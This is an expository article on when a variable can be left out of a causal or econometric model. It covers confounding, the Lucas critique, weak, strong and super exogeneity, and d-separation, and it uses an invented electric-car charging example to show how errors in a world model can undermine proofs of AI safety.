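# When a variable can be left out of a model: causal sufficiency, Markov blankets and exogeneity

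## What can go wrong when a variable is left out

An omitted variable is a quantity that a model leaves out. Every model has them, and most are harmless. An engineer can predict the load on a bridge without knowing the colour of the lorries, for example. But some omissions bias a model's estimates. In linear regression, suppose that an outcome y depends on two inputs, so that y = a + bx + cz + noise, and that an analyst with no data on z regresses y on x alone. As the sample grows, the estimated coefficient on x approaches b + cd, where d is the slope from a regression of z on x. The error, cd, is zero if z has no effect on y (c = 0) or is uncorrelated with x (d = 0). Otherwise, the estimate wrongly includes part of z's effect in the effect of x.

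Econometricians since the 1950s, and researchers on causal graphs since the 1980s, have worked out general conditions under which leaving out a variable provably doesn't bias a model's predictions. These conditions include exogeneity, d-separation, Markov blankets and causal sufficiency. They recently gained a new use in AI safety, where some researchers propose to prove AI systems safe against a mathematical model of the world. Any mistake in the model would carry over to the proof, including a mistake about which variables can be left out.

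### Observing and intervening

A causal graph has a node for each variable and an arrow from each variable to those it directly affects. *The Effects of Interventions* (Pearl, Glymour and Jewell, 2016) gives the example of ice cream sales, violent crime and temperature. Hot weather raises both sales and crime, so the graph has an arrow from temperature to each of them and no arrow between sales and crime. Temperature is a confounder, a common cause of an action (selling ice cream) and an outcome (crime) that makes their observed association differ from the action's effect. Among days with the same temperature, the association disappears. Statisticians call this conditional independence. X and Y are independent given Z if, once Z is known, X gives no further information about Y, that is, if P(y | x, z) = P(y | z).

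Someone who searches the records for days with low ice cream sales will find less crime on them, because most of those days were cold. This is conditioning on low sales, which selects cases without changing anything. Someone who shuts every ice cream shop in town is intervening, and will find as much crime as before. Pearl, Glymour and Jewell write P(Y = y | X = x) for the probability that Y = y among cases where X happened to be x, and P(Y = y | do(X = x)) for the probability that Y = y when someone sets X to x from outside. On the graph, an intervention on X deletes every arrow that points into X, because X no longer depends on its usual causes.

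No amount of data alone can recover the distinction. Pearl (2009) explains in *Causal inference in statistics* that a probability distribution does not determine how it would differ if external conditions changed. That information has to come from causal assumptions, which only an experiment can verify.

This is awkward for proofs of safety, which are about interventions. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) describes a family of approaches with three components. The world model is a mathematical description of how an AI system's outputs affect the world. The safety specification is a formal statement, in the world model's variables, of which outcomes are acceptable. The verifier produces a checkable proof or bound that the outputs meet the specification, given the world model. According to the paper, the world model need not be complete, though it should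 cover every future effect relevant to the specification. It must predict what would happen as a result of a given output, which means predicting outcomes under do(x). The relevant bias is therefore the gap between the model's probability of harm under do(x) and the true probability of harm under do(x).

### A charging signal

Suppose an AI system helps manage an electricity grid. On any evening, it can send a neighbourhood's electric cars a low-price signal (X = 1) or send nothing (X = 0). The harm (Y = 1) is an overload of the local transformer, which connects a handful of homes to the grid. The probability of an overload depends on whether most cars in the neighbourhood charge automatically on the signal (U = 1) or wait for their owners to decide (U = 0). The world model contains X and Y but omits U.

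The numbers below are invented, but they illustrate a real concern. In *Electric Vehicles and the Energy Transition*, Bailey, Brown and colleagues (2024) ran a field experiment with 202 electric cars in Alberta and randomly assigned 70 of them to a reward for charging in off-peak hours. The reward moved charging out of the evening peak but bunched it together, and violations of transformer capacity more than doubled compared with peak periods before the experiment. No equipment failed, because the transformers were virtual: the researchers grouped cars in tens as though each group shared one. But they note that many charging apps already schedule charging for cheap hours, which makes this bunching more likely.

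| | U = 0 (owners decide) | U = 1 (cars charge on the signal) |
|---|---|---|
| Share of neighbourhoods | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Probability that past operators sent the signal | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| Overload risk with the signal | 0.02 | 0.20 |
| Overload risk without it | 0.01 | 0.05 |

The human operators who ran the grid before the AI system knew their neighbourhoods, and mostly held the signal back where it was dangerous. They logged the signal and the overloads but not the reason for their choices. Of the evenings on which they sent the signal, four in five therefore come from neighbourhoods with U = 0, and the overload rate on those evenings is

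P(Y = 1 | X = 1) = 0.8 × 0.02 + 0.2 × 0.20 = 5.6%.

An AI system that sends the signal without regard to U will meet automatic charging in half of all neighbourhoods. The true risk is then

P(Y = 1 | do(X = 1)) = 0.5 × 0.02 + 0.5 × 0.20 = 11%.

The second line is an instance of what Pearl, Glymour and Jewell call the adjustment formula, P(y | do(x)) = Σ P(y | x, u) P(u), where the sum is over the values of u. Its derivation assumes that intervening on X changes neither the distribution of U nor the way Y responds to X and U together. The two calculations differ only in how they weight the values of U. Conditioning weights each value by how common it was when operators sent the signal, and intervening weights it by how common it is overall.

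Suppose the safety specification allows an overload risk of at most 8%. A verifier that uses the logged 5.6% will approve the signal with a valid proof, even though the actual risk is three percentage points above the limit.

### Confounding in the data

The model in the example went wrong because U influenced both the operators' choices and the overloads. The signal looked safer in the logs than it was because careful operators sent it less often where cars charge automatically. If they had instead sent it with probability 0.8 in those places and 0.2 elsewhere, the logs would have shown a risk of 16.4% and the model would have overestimated the danger. In the original logs, the signal appears to add 1.4 percentage points to the overload risk (5.6% against 4.2% without it), but it really adds 8 (11% against 3%). Confounding can even reverse the sign of an effect. In a drug example that Pearl,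 Glymour and Jewell work through, the pooled records suggest that patients do worse on the drug, but after adjustment for gender, 83.2% would recover with it and 78.2% without.

In *Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Under Confounding*, Venkatesh and Malikopoulos (2025) study systems that plan using a model of their environment learned from logs, when an unobserved context influenced the logged behaviour. They call the conventional methods "fundamentally inconsistent" in this setting because the logged transitions and rewards do not correspond to the interventional quantities that the planner needs. More data of the same kind would not fix this, because a statistically inconsistent method need not approach the truth as its sample grows.

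The verifier also could not detect the error from the logs. In a second world where all neighbourhoods are alike, operators toss a coin, and the overload risk is 5.6% with the signal and 4.2% without it, the records of X and Y would be statistically indistinguishable from those in the example. Yet in that world the verifier would be right to approve. This is what Pearl's claim that statistical methods alone can neither detect nor correct confounding bias means in practice.

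Yu (2026), in *On the Capability Separation Between World-Model Policy Learning and Imitated World-Action Models*, gives three conditions under which logs suffice for choosing actions. A world model used for this purpose must supply P(Y | H, do(A = a)), where H is the recorded history, A the action and Y the outcome. The logged frequency p(Y | H, A) equals this quantity if consistency, exchangeability and positivity hold. Consistency requires that the outcome recorded after an action is the one that would have occurred if the action had been set from outside. Exchangeability requires that, given the history, the choice of action is independent of the outcomes that each possible action would have produced. Positivity requires that every action under consideration had some chance of being taken in every relevant history. The charging logs satisfy positivity, since operators sometimes sent the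 signal in both kinds of neighbourhood, but they violate exchangeability. Yu also constructs a family of two-action environments in which any learner with only observational data must, in the worst case, do worse than the best available policy, while a single informative intervention is enough to close the gap.

If the operators had decided by coin toss, the overload rate in the logs would have been 11% on signal evenings, and the model would have been right without including U. Where nobody can experiment, Venkatesh and Malikopoulos use proxy variables, observable quantities that carry information about the hidden context. This recovers the confounded rewards under certain invertibility conditions, so further assumptions replace the missing experiment.

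### An omitted variable that responds to the outputs

Randomised data do not settle everything. Suppose that the AI system goes into regular use and that owners, finding cheap electricity on offer most evenings, switch their cars to automatic charging. The share of neighbourhoods with U = 1 rises from 0.5 to 0.9, and the risk becomes

0.1 × 0.02 + 0.9 × 0.20 = 18.2%.

The estimate of 11% is still correct for what one signal would do in a neighbourhood as it stands today. But the intervention is now a standing practice of sending signals, which changes habits, so the assumption that the distribution of U stays the same under intervention no longer holds. A coin-toss trial could easily miss this. If it lasted a few weeks, owners would have had little reason to change their settings, and the trial would still have returned 11%.

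Pearl, Glymour and Jewell assume that an intervention has no "side effects" on later variables beyond those in the graph. Any such effects must be added to the model explicitly. They also show that adjusting for a variable which the treatment itself changes, such as blood pressure at the end of a drug trial, gives the wrong answer. A variable like U can be a confounder in the old data and a consequence of the system's outputs after deployment, so the two cases need different calculations.

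Dalrymple and colleagues give an example from driving. A million safe miles by an autonomous vehicle may support a low estimate of its failure rate, but the estimate may no longer hold if human drivers get used to such vehicles and become more aggressive around them.

The distribution of an omitted variable can also differ between data and deployment because the data came from unusual people. Several trials had found large effects from managed charging, in which owners let a utility or an app schedule their cars' charging, but the participants were volunteers. (The Alberta cars belonged to volunteers too.) *If you build it, they may not come* (Burlig, Bushnell and Rapson, 2026) instead randomised offers across 12,174 households, covering most of the electric-car owners at a Californian utility. Only 1.0% enrolled when the offer carried no monthly payment, and 4.6% when it carried $40 a month,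 and the researchers could rule out even modest effects of the offer on electricity consumption. The omitted variable was willingness to hand over control of one's car, which no system's output had shifted. Although the earlier trials had randomised properly among their participants, a forecast for the whole utility based on them would still have been badly wrong.

### Memory lost between steps

A model can be exactly right about each evening and wrong about two evenings in a row. Return to the case where half of all neighbourhoods charge automatically and habits do not change, and let the AI system send the signal to one neighbourhood on two consecutive evenings. A model without U that applies the correct 11% afresh each time puts the probability of two overloads at 0.11 × 0.11 = 1.2%. But the neighbourhood is the same on both evenings, and so is its value of U. If the overloads are otherwise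 independent, the true probability is

0.5 × 0.02² + 0.5 × 0.20² = 2.0%.

If a specification allowed at most a 1.5% probability of two successive overloads, the neighbourhood would meet it according to the model but not in reality. An overload on Monday raises the probability that the neighbourhood's cars charge automatically from 50% to 91%, and so raises the risk of an overload on Tuesday from 11% to 18.4%. A model that treats the evenings as independent cannot represent this change. Such a model can also overestimate risk. It gives a 20.8% probability of at least one overload in two evenings, when the true probability is 20.0%.

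U only persists in this example, but other omitted variables accumulate. Bailey and colleagues note that transformers can carry up to twice their rated load for short periods, but that frequent overloading shortens their life and makes failure more likely. A model that omits wear will treat the hundredth overload like the first. Wear is the hidden memory here, and the system's own outputs also affect it.

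### When averaging does no harm

If none of these three things happens, leaving U out does not bias the model. Suppose that the operators tossed coins, that habits stay as they are, and that the specification concerns single evenings in neighbourhoods which the system does not select by type. The model's 11% is then the average of 2% and 20%, weighted by how often the system will meet each type of neighbourhood. The model is still less useful than one that includes U, because it cannot pick out the neighbourhoods where the signal is nearly safe.

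In a structural equation model, each variable is a function of its causes and a noise term. Rubenstein, Weichwald and colleagues (2017) prove in *Causal Consistency of Structural Equation Models* that one can drop variables that have no effects within the model and, if the model has no cycles, variables that none of the interventions under consideration acts on. The smaller model still correctly predicts the effects of all those interventions.

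The theorem's conditions correspond closely to the failures above. Dropping a common cause generally makes the noise terms of its effects dependent on one another, and the smaller model is correct only if it keeps this dependence. Someone who takes the 5.6% from the logs as the effect of the signal has dropped U and treated the noise in X and Y as independent. Multiplying 11% by 11% makes the same mistake about the noise on successive evenings. The theorem also excludes interventions on the dropped variables, so it doesn't cover a deployment that changes charging habits.

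### Omitting a variable and omitting its origin

Leaving a variable out of a model is different from keeping the variable but leaving out how its value is determined. Omitting the operators' decision rule in the example, with its probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2, is the second kind of omission. If the logs recorded U, an analyst could calculate the 11% from the overload risks and the shares of neighbourhoods without knowing the rule. The rule leads to error only because U is missing. Much of the econometric work on exogeneity concerns when a modeller may take an input as given and ignore the process behind it.

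Dalrymple and colleagues suggest a more radical version for human behaviour, which they doubt anyone can model both accurately and interpretably. The world model may list a set of possible behaviours for each person without attaching probabilities to them, and the verifier must then establish safety for every behaviour in the set. Computer scientists call this nondeterminism. For the charging signal, it means keeping U as a variable without assigning probabilities to its values. The verifier finds a risk of 2% for one value and 20% for the other, and rejects the signal because 20% exceeds the limit of 8%. The rejection does not depend on the share of automatic neighbourhoods, so it still holds if that share shifts from 0.5 to 0.9. The drawback is that the verifier would also reject the signal if only one neighbourhood in ten charged automatically, even though the true risk would then be 3.8%.

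## Exogeneity in econometrics, 1950 to 1983

Economists call a variable exogenous if their model takes its values as given, and endogenous if the model explains them. Deciding which variables to take as given became a research problem at the Cowles Commission, a group of economists and statisticians who worked in Chicago in the 1940s and early 1950s. They modelled economies as systems of equations.

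### What the Cowles economists meant

In *When is an Equation System Complete for Statistical Purposes?* (1950, reprinted in Hendry and Morgan 1995), Tjalling Koopmans found that economists used two principles to decide which variables to treat as exogenous. Under the departmental principle, a variable is exogenous if it lies wholly or partly outside economics, like the weather, population or technological change. Under the causal principle, it is exogenous if it influences the other variables in the model and they do not influence it. Koopmans noted that economists often apply the causal principle loosely, presuming that the other variables have only a small influence on the exogenous one. He also noted that the two principles do not always agree. For example, an engineer might take the charging habits of car owners as given because habits are a matter for psychologists, but if price signals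 change those habits, the habits are not exogenous in the causal sense.

Herbert Simon looked for a causal order in a model's equations. If one can solve some of the equations without the rest, the variables they determine come first, and the variables that depend on those come later. But in *Models of Man* (1957), Simon stressed that causal order refers to a model and not to the "real" world. A variable that comes first in one system of equations may no longer do so when someone adds a missing equation.

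Jacob Marschak, who was interested in policy, argued in 1953 that a relation fitted to past data is good enough while the structure that produced the data stays in place. Someone who plans to change part of that structure has to know which parameters will stay the same. James Heckman, in a later history of causal parameters in economics, counts this idea of a policy-invariant parameter as part of the Cowles Commission's legacy.

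For estimation, an exogenous variable also had to be independent of the noise in the equations, which stands for everything the equations leave out. For time series, this requirement has a weaker and a stronger form. Pollock, in *Weak Exogeneity*, calls an input predetermined if it is uncorrelated with present and future noise, and strictly exogenous if it is also uncorrelated with past noise.

Defining exogeneity in terms of noise is a problem because the noise depends on which coefficient is of interest. Leamer (1985), in *Vector Autoregressions for Causal Inference?*, shows this with the equation y = bx + Z, where Z is unobserved. The equation can also be written as y = (b + 1)x + W, where W = Z − x. If Z averages zero at every value of x, then W averages −x. So x is exogenous if the coefficient of interest is b, but not if it is b + 1. Leamer found three meanings of "exogenous" in use.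 Theorists used the word for variables that their theory does not explain, and applied economists used it for inputs to a regression that gives good estimates of the parameters they care about. Time-series analysts used it for inputs whose past, present and future values are all uninformative about the average error.

### The Lucas critique

By the early 1970s, economists were using large models to simulate untried policies. They estimated the coefficients from past data and then fed in a different path for taxes or the money supply. In *Econometric Policy Evaluation* (1976), Robert Lucas argued that such simulations were useless for guiding policy, because the coefficients partly describe how people responded to past policies.

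One of his examples is the Phillips curve, the observed tendency of output and employment to be high when inflation is high. Lucas imagines producers who see the price of their own good but not the general price level. If their price is higher than they expected, demand for their good may have risen, which is a reason to produce more. Or all prices may have risen, which is not. They hedge, and the average over all markets is

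y = k(Δp − π), with k = b × τ² / (σ² + τ²).

Here y is output relative to its trend, Δp is inflation and π is the average inflation that producers have learned to expect. The number b measures how strongly they respond to a change in relative prices, τ² is the variance of relative prices, and σ² is the variance of the general price level around its expected value.

Suppose that k = 0.5 and that inflation has averaged 2% for years. The data will lie around the line y = 0.5Δp − 1, and an economist who fits this line will conclude that inflation of 6% keeps output 2% above trend. If the government adopts 6% as its permanent target, producers come to expect 6%, and output returns to trend because 0.5 × (6 − 6) = 0. The intercept of the line has moved from −1 to −3. The slope also depends on policy. If σ² and τ² start out equal and a more erratic policy triples σ², the fraction in the formula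 falls from a half to a quarter, and k falls from 0.5 to 0.25.

Lucas also estimated how large such errors could be. Hall and Jorgenson had calculated the effect of a tax credit for investment by assuming that firms thought it was permanent. But governments use such credits to fight recessions, so firms have reason to expect them to lapse. If the credit lapses, a machine bought at a discount this year will be worth the full price next year. Assuming a cost of capital of 14% and depreciation of 15% a year, Lucas found that a frequent credit that never lasted would raise investment about seven times as much as a permanent one. For a credit that stays off for five years on average and then on for one, the ratio was about 4.5, though he expected a more realistic treatment of delays to lower it somewhat.

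Economists had written next period's state as F(y, x, θ, ε), where y is the current state, x is policy, ε is a random shock and θ is a fixed set of behavioural parameters. Lucas replaced θ with θ(λ), where λ describes the rule by which the government sets x. He concluded that "any change in policy will systematically alter the structure of econometric models". Forecasters kept refitting their equations and shifting the intercepts to match recent errors. This kept short-term forecasts accurate while θ drifted, but it did not help economists work out what a new rule would do, so accurate forecasts did not show that a model could be used to evaluate policy. Lucas thought economists could still evaluate a new rule if people understood it and the effect of λ on θ could be learned from past data.

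The critique applies to relations that depend on people's expectations. A transformer's tolerance for heat, for example, does not depend on the pricing rule. Lucas's examples show that the coefficients could shift a great deal, not that they had. Leamer complained nine years later that the profession had moved a long way in response to an "untested theoretical suggestion". The critique is still hard to dismiss for any model that includes people, and it made a definition of exogeneity more urgent. An economist who wanted to take an input as given had to be able to say for what purpose and under which policy changes.

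### Weak exogeneity

Robert Engle, David Hendry and Jean-François Richard supplied the definitions in *Exogeneity*, a paper they circulated in 1979 and published in 1983. In the 1979 version, they observe that nobody seemed to have proposed an unambiguous definition. Following Koopmans, they call a variable exogenous for a particular purpose if an analysis can treat it as given without losing relevant information. They define exogeneity by the distribution of the observed variables, which avoids the problem with noise terms.

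Let y be the outcome and z the input. Their joint distribution at time t, given everything that happened before, depends on some parameters θ. One can always split it into two factors:

D(y, z | past; θ) = D(y | z, past; φ1) × D(z | past; φ2).

The first factor is the conditional model, which has parameters φ1 and describes the outcome for a given value of the input z. The second is the marginal model, which has parameters φ2 and describes where z comes from. An analyst who leaves the origin of z out of the model drops the second factor.

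Let ψ be the parameters of interest, the numbers that the analyst wants to know. Then z is weakly exogenous for ψ if

- ψ is a function of φ1 alone, and
- φ1 and φ2 are variation free, meaning that every allowed value of φ1 can occur together with every allowed value of φ2.

This works because the logarithm of the likelihood, the probability of the data as a function of the parameters, is the sum of a term containing only φ1 and a term containing only φ2. Maximising the first term is enough to find the best-fitting φ1, and because the parameters are variation free, no information about φ2 would rule out any value of φ1. Weak exogeneity therefore permits inference about ψ from the conditional model alone.

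If ψ is a function of φ1 but the two sets of parameters are not variation free, the analyst loses precision. Pollock's example is the cobweb model of a farm market. This year's price depends on this year's harvest, p = βq + ε, and farmers decide how much to plant based on last year's price, q = s × (last year's p) + ν. The noise terms ε and ν are independent, so a regression of price on harvest recovers β. Suppose the analyst also knows that prices in this market settle down after a shock. Substituting the second equation into the first shows that each year's price is βs times last year's plus noise, so prices settle down only if βs lies between −1 and 1. If s is 0.5, then β must lie between −2 and 2. The supply equation thus contains information about β, and the harvest is no longer weakly exogenous for it. The regression of price on harvest still approaches the right answer as the sample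 grows, but it does not use this information.

The consequences are worse if ψ is not a function of φ1 at all, because the conditional model then estimates a quantity other than ψ. More data only makes the estimate of that quantity more precise.

### Strong exogeneity and Granger causality

To forecast several steps ahead, one needs future values of the input, and these may depend on what happens to the outcome in the meantime. Clive Granger had given a definition in 1969 that captures this. The outcome y Granger-causes the input z if past values of y improve the prediction of z beyond what past values of z already provide. It does not Granger-cause z if

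D(z | past z, past y) = D(z | past z).

Strong exogeneity is weak exogeneity plus the condition that y does not Granger-cause z. A forecaster can then project z from its own history and use the whole projected path in the conditional model to forecast y at any horizon, without revising z in light of the forecasts for y.

This procedure fails in the cobweb model. A poor harvest raises the price, and the high price makes farmers plant more the next year. If someone assumes a fixed path of harvests and computes five years of prices from p = βq + ε, the prices will be wrong from the second year on, even if β is correct. A forecast for one year ahead still works if it is made once the harvest is in.

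*Causalidad y Exogeneidad* (Arellano and Garcia, 1983) says that the main attraction of Granger's idea is that it can be tested on data, but warns that economists had abused it. A falling barometer improves the prediction of storms without causing them. Leamer proposed calling the relation "precedence" instead. Granger causality is also a poor test of whether a regression has the right coefficient. In the cobweb model without the stability condition, the harvest is weakly exogenous for β even though price Granger-causes it. Conversely, if the operators never looked at past overloads, there would be no feedback in the charging logs, but the logged risk of 5.6% would still be the wrong number for a new policy.

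### Super exogeneity

Variation freeness is about which combinations of parameters are possible. It leaves open whether φ1 would change if someone actually changed φ2, which was Lucas's concern. Super exogeneity adds this requirement. The input z is super exogenous for ψ if it is weakly exogenous and φ1 is invariant to a stated class of interventions on φ2. Hendry and Santos (2010), in *An Automatic Test of Super Exogeneity*, write the condition as

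∂φ1 / ∂φ2 = 0 for every φ2 in the class C.

They add that no process is invariant to all possible changes, so a claim of super exogeneity means little until someone specifies the class of changes, C. For changes in that class, one may estimate the conditional model under the old policy and use it to work out the effect of a new one. Super exogeneity does not require strong exogeneity. If the outcome feeds back to the input, the conditional model remains valid under the new policy, but a long-range forecast also requires a model of the feedback.

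Leamer defined exogeneity similarly, as invariance of the conditional distribution under a specified family of modifications. He was pessimistic about establishing it, because no one can tell from a data set which of its features will survive a change that has not yet happened. Later econometricians devised tests that use past changes in φ2.

### When the mean of the input leaks in

The normal distribution makes all of this concrete. Suppose that z is the evening discount on electricity in cents and y is the load from car charging in a neighbourhood in kilowatts. The two are jointly normal. The discount has mean m and variance v, and its covariance with the load is c. The theory is that the average load depends on the average discount,

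E(y) = a + βm,

and β is the parameter of interest. This describes owners who act on the discount they have come to expect, which is the case Lucas had in mind.

To derive the regression of y on z, look for the number γ that makes y − γz uncorrelated with z. The covariance of y − γz with z is c − γv, which is zero if γ = c/v. For jointly normal variables, zero correlation implies independence, so z carries no information about y − γz. Its mean is therefore a + βm − γm whatever the value of z, and adding γz back gives

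E(y | z) = a + (β − γ)m + γz.

The conditional model's parameters φ1 are the intercept a + (β − γ)m, the slope γ and the variance of y around the line, which is the variance of y minus c²/v. The marginal model's parameters φ2 are m and v.

If γ = β, the term with m vanishes, the line is a + βz, and the regression slope is the structural parameter. This happens if c = βv, for example because owners respond to the actual discount each evening, with noise that is independent of it. If γ differs from β, the regression slope does not equal β, and the intercept depends on the mean of the input, so the line shifts whenever the mean does.

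Suppose that a = 50 and that owners add 4 kilowatts for each cent of discount they expect (β = 4), but only 1 kilowatt for each cent by which tonight's discount exceeds what they expect, because few of them check the app (γ = 1). With an average discount of 5 cents, the regression line is 65 + z. A planner who wants to raise the average to 10 cents uses this line to predict a load of 75 kilowatts. Once owners get used to the larger discount, the actual load is 50 + 4 × 10 = 90, and a new regression would give 80 + z. The planner's error of 15 kilowatts equals (β − γ) times the change in the average discount.

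The planner could not have detected the problem from the old data, because with m fixed at 5, the values a = 65 and β = 1 imply exactly the same distribution of loads and discounts as a = 50 and β = 4. The planner could distinguish the two pairs only if the average discount changed. The same problem arises with the Phillips curve. In Lucas's model, expected inflation has no effect on average output, so β = 0 and γ = k, and the intercept includes the term −kπ.

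Hendry and Santos list four conditions under which a regression with constant coefficients is safe to use for policy. The slope γ must be constant over time, it must equal β, the conditional parameters must be invariant to the class of interventions, and the variance around the line must be constant. Each condition can hold or fail separately. Together, they imply that if the variance of the discount rises, its covariance with the load must rise in proportion, so that c/v stays equal to β. A slope may have been constant so far only because the variances happened not to change.

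### Exogenous for which parameter?

In the example, the discount is weakly exogenous for γ but not for β, so whether it is exogenous depends on which of the two one wants to know. An operator who wants to predict tonight's load from tonight's discount, with habits as they are, needs only the line 65 + z, while a planner choosing a new average discount needs β.

This does not depend on the normal distribution either. Pearl (2010), in *Exogeneity Revisited*, makes the same point with two yes-or-no variables, X and Y. Write p01 for the probability that X = 0 and Y = 1, and similarly for the other three cases. The ratio p00p11 / (p01p10), called the odds ratio, depends only on P(y | x), so it can be estimated without knowing P(x). The ratio p00p01 / (p10p11) contains the same four probabilities but cannot be computed without P(x). For the charging logs, the overload rates of 5.6% with the signal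 and 4.2% without it are enough to calculate the odds ratio, which is about 1.35. Calculating the overall overload rate of 4.9% also requires the share of evenings on which operators sent the signal, which was one half.

Pearl's main objection to the 1983 definitions is that they do not distinguish structural parameters from statistical ones. The charging example shows why this distinction matters.

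### The charging signal again

In the logs without U (whether most cars in a neighbourhood charge automatically), the conditional parameters φ1 are the two overload rates, 5.6% and 4.2%, and the marginal parameter φ2 is the 50% share of evenings with a signal. Any overload rates are compatible with any share, so the signal is weakly exogenous for the two rates. But a safety proof needs the 11% risk under intervention, which is not a function of φ1, or even of φ1 and φ2 together. The world with identical neighbourhoods and operators who toss coins has the same φ1 and φ2, but its risk under intervention is 5.6%.

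Super exogeneity also fails. The logged risk was 5.6%, 11% or 16.4%, depending on how the operators chose where to send the signal, but the signal went out on half of all evenings under all three rules. φ1 therefore takes a different value under each rule while φ2 stays the same, so a modeller could not detect a change of policy by monitoring how often signals are sent.

Once U is in the model, the conditional parameters are the four overload risks, one for each combination of signal and neighbourhood type. Given the share of each type, the signal is now weakly exogenous for the risk. It is also super exogenous for any change in when and where the system sends it, as long as the four risks stay the same. Sending signals so often that they wear out the transformers would fall outside this class of interventions, because it would raise the 20% risk in automatic neighbourhoods.

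The remaining input is the share of automatic neighbourhoods, which starts at 50%. Suppose that the world model takes this share as given, but that each month of regular signals leads a fifth of the other neighbourhoods to switch to automatic charging. The share then rises to 60%, 68%, 74.4% and 79.5% over the next four months. The overload risk with the signal is 2% plus 18% times the share, so it rises from 11% to 12.8%, 14.2%, 15.4% and 16.3%. A forecast made at the start with a fixed share gives 11% for every month. If the safety specification allowed a risk of up to 12%, the verifier would approve all five months of signals, but the system would exceed the limit from the second month.

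All four overload risks in this model are correct, but strong exogeneity has failed. Past signals now help to predict the share, so the system's outputs Granger-cause an input that the model treats as external. The share was constant under the old operators, so projecting it from that period leaves out the effect of signals, which will now change it. The modeller can add an equation for how habits respond to signals, which makes the share endogenous, or measure the share again each month and claim safety only for the month ahead.

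## d-separation and Markov blankets, 1986 to 2025

Exogeneity concerns one input to a model and the parameters being estimated. With a causal graph, one can ask more broadly which variables are relevant to a particular prediction. The arrows alone are often enough to answer this, without estimating any probabilities, using a rule called d-separation (the d stands for "directional"). Judea Pearl proposed the rule in the mid-1980s, and he, Thomas Verma and Dan Geiger then proved what it guarantees.

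### Chains, forks and colliders

The d-separation rule applies to graphs without cycles, in which no path along the arrows leads from a variable back to itself. Geiger and Pearl (1988), in *On the Logic of Causal Models*, explain it with an example in which rain wets the pavement and the wet pavement makes John slip. In this chain, rain → wet pavement → slip, rain is informative about slipping only to someone who doesn't already know whether the pavement is wet. The same applies to a fork, which has a common cause in the middle. In ice cream sales ← temperature → crime, sales are informative about crime only to someone who doesn't already know the temperature.

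Colliders work the other way round, because observing one makes its independent causes dependent. Suppose a broken pipe can also wet the pavement, so that rain → wet pavement ← broken pipe. If rain and a broken pipe are independent, each has a probability of 10% and always wets the pavement, and nothing else does, then seeing wet pavement raises the probability of rain to 0.1/0.19, or 53%. Learning that a pipe is broken lowers it back to 10%, because the pipe already explains the water. Seeing John slip also makes the two causes dependent, since it is evidence that the pavement was wet.

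For the general rule, a path is any sequence of arrows that connects two variables, whichever way the arrows point, and the descendants of a variable are those one can reach from it by following the arrows. A set of variables Z blocks a path if

- the path contains a chain or a fork whose middle variable is in Z, or
- the path contains a collider, and neither the collider nor any of its descendants is in Z.

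Z d-separates X from Y if it blocks every path between them.

### What the rule guarantees

A distribution fits a graph if its joint probability is the product of P(v | parents of v) over all variables v. Verma proved in 1986 that d-separation is sound, meaning that if Z d-separates X from Y, then X and Y are independent given Z in every distribution that fits the graph. The proof in Verma and Pearl (1988), *Causal Networks*, builds up the graph one variable at a time and uses only four general properties of independence, so the result does not require linear relations or normal noise.

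Geiger and Pearl also showed that d-separation is complete, meaning that if Z does not d-separate X from Y, then at least one distribution that fits the graph makes X and Y dependent given Z. So no other rule that uses only the arrows can find more independences.

Although d-separation is complete, some distributions lack a dependence that their graph allows. Shachter (1998), in *Bayes-Ball*, describes a contest in which the player wins a prize if two coins match. Each coin has an arrow to the prize, but if the coins are fair, seeing only one doesn't change the probability of winning, even though the two together determine the result. A distribution is faithful to its graph if it has no independences beyond those implied by d-separation.

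Unfaithful distributions are rare in one sense. Meek (1995), in *Strong completeness and faithfulness in Bayesian networks*, proved for discrete variables that if a graph's probabilities are drawn at random from any smooth distribution, the chance of an unfaithful result is zero. In the contest, the extra independences disappear if each coin lands heads with probability 0.501. But Meek also pointed out that near violations are the real problem when learning a graph from data. With those coins, the player's chance of winning is 50.1% if the first coin shows heads and 49.9% if it shows tails, and detecting the difference would take about a million rounds.

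Soundness also means that observations can refute a graph. If the graph implies an independence but the variables are dependent, the graph is wrong. *Causality and Semantic Separation* (2026) proves that test oracles based on d-separation can falsify world models through observation. It also proves a converse, that the d-separation check must succeed if no possible test could fail the oracle. But a modeller can run only some of the possible tests, and only on recorded variables.

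### Which variables a query needs

Computing probabilities in a large network can be very slow, so researchers looked for parts they could delete without changing the answer. A query asks for the distribution of some target variables, given known values of some evidence variables. Lin and Druzdzel (1997), in *Computational Advantages of Relevance Reasoning in Bayesian Belief Networks*, credit the idea of a barren node to Shachter (1986), in *Evaluating Influence Diagrams*. A node is barren if it is neither a target nor evidence and any descendants it has are also barren.

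Barren nodes can be removed without changing P(q, k). To find P(q, k), one multiplies all the factors P(v | parents of v) and sums over every variable outside Q and K. If such a variable x has no children, it appears only in its own factor, P(x | parents of x), which sums to 1 over all values of x. Therefore x drops out of the calculation, so an unobserved effect with no children carries no information about its causes. Any parents of x that are outside Q and K and now have no children can be removed in the same way. The process ends when only the targets, the evidence and their ancestors remain.

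Baker and Boult (1991), in *Pruning Bayesian Networks for Efficient Computation*, combine this with d-separation into an exact rule:

1. Remove every node that K d-separates from Q.
2. Remove barren nodes until every node without children is in Q or K.
3. Remove all arrows that no longer join two remaining nodes.

The smaller network gives exactly the same answer to the query, and Baker and Boult prove that no further pruning is possible from the arrows alone. They also show why independence does not identify every variable that can be removed. If there is no evidence and the target has no parents, the second step removes everything else, even though the target's descendants may all depend on it. For a query about do(x), one first deletes the arrows into X and then prunes.

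Lin and Druzdzel report that leaving out irrelevant nodes sped up inference on a big medical network by almost three orders of magnitude. But they stress that relevance depends on the model, the targets and the evidence. Targets can't be pruned, so a safety specification that mentions many variables leaves little to remove. New evidence can also make a deleted node relevant again. In a model of transformer overloads, a resident's complaint about flickering lights is a barren node, which can be pruned, until someone receives such a complaint. Baker and Boult's simplest remedy is to prune the original network again, which requires keeping a copy of it.

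Lin and Druzdzel call an ancestor a nuisance node if it affects the calculation but lies on no unblocked path from the evidence to the target. One can sum it into its child's probabilities and then delete it. In the charging example, U (whether most of a neighbourhood's cars charge automatically on the low-price signal) is a nuisance node when the AI system sets the signal X from outside. The overload risks for the two values of U, 2% and 20%, then average to 11%. In the old operators' logs, U also influenced X, so it lies on the path X ← U → Y from the signal to the overload. Averaging over U's overall distribution would therefore make a prediction from those logs wrong.

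### Markov blankets

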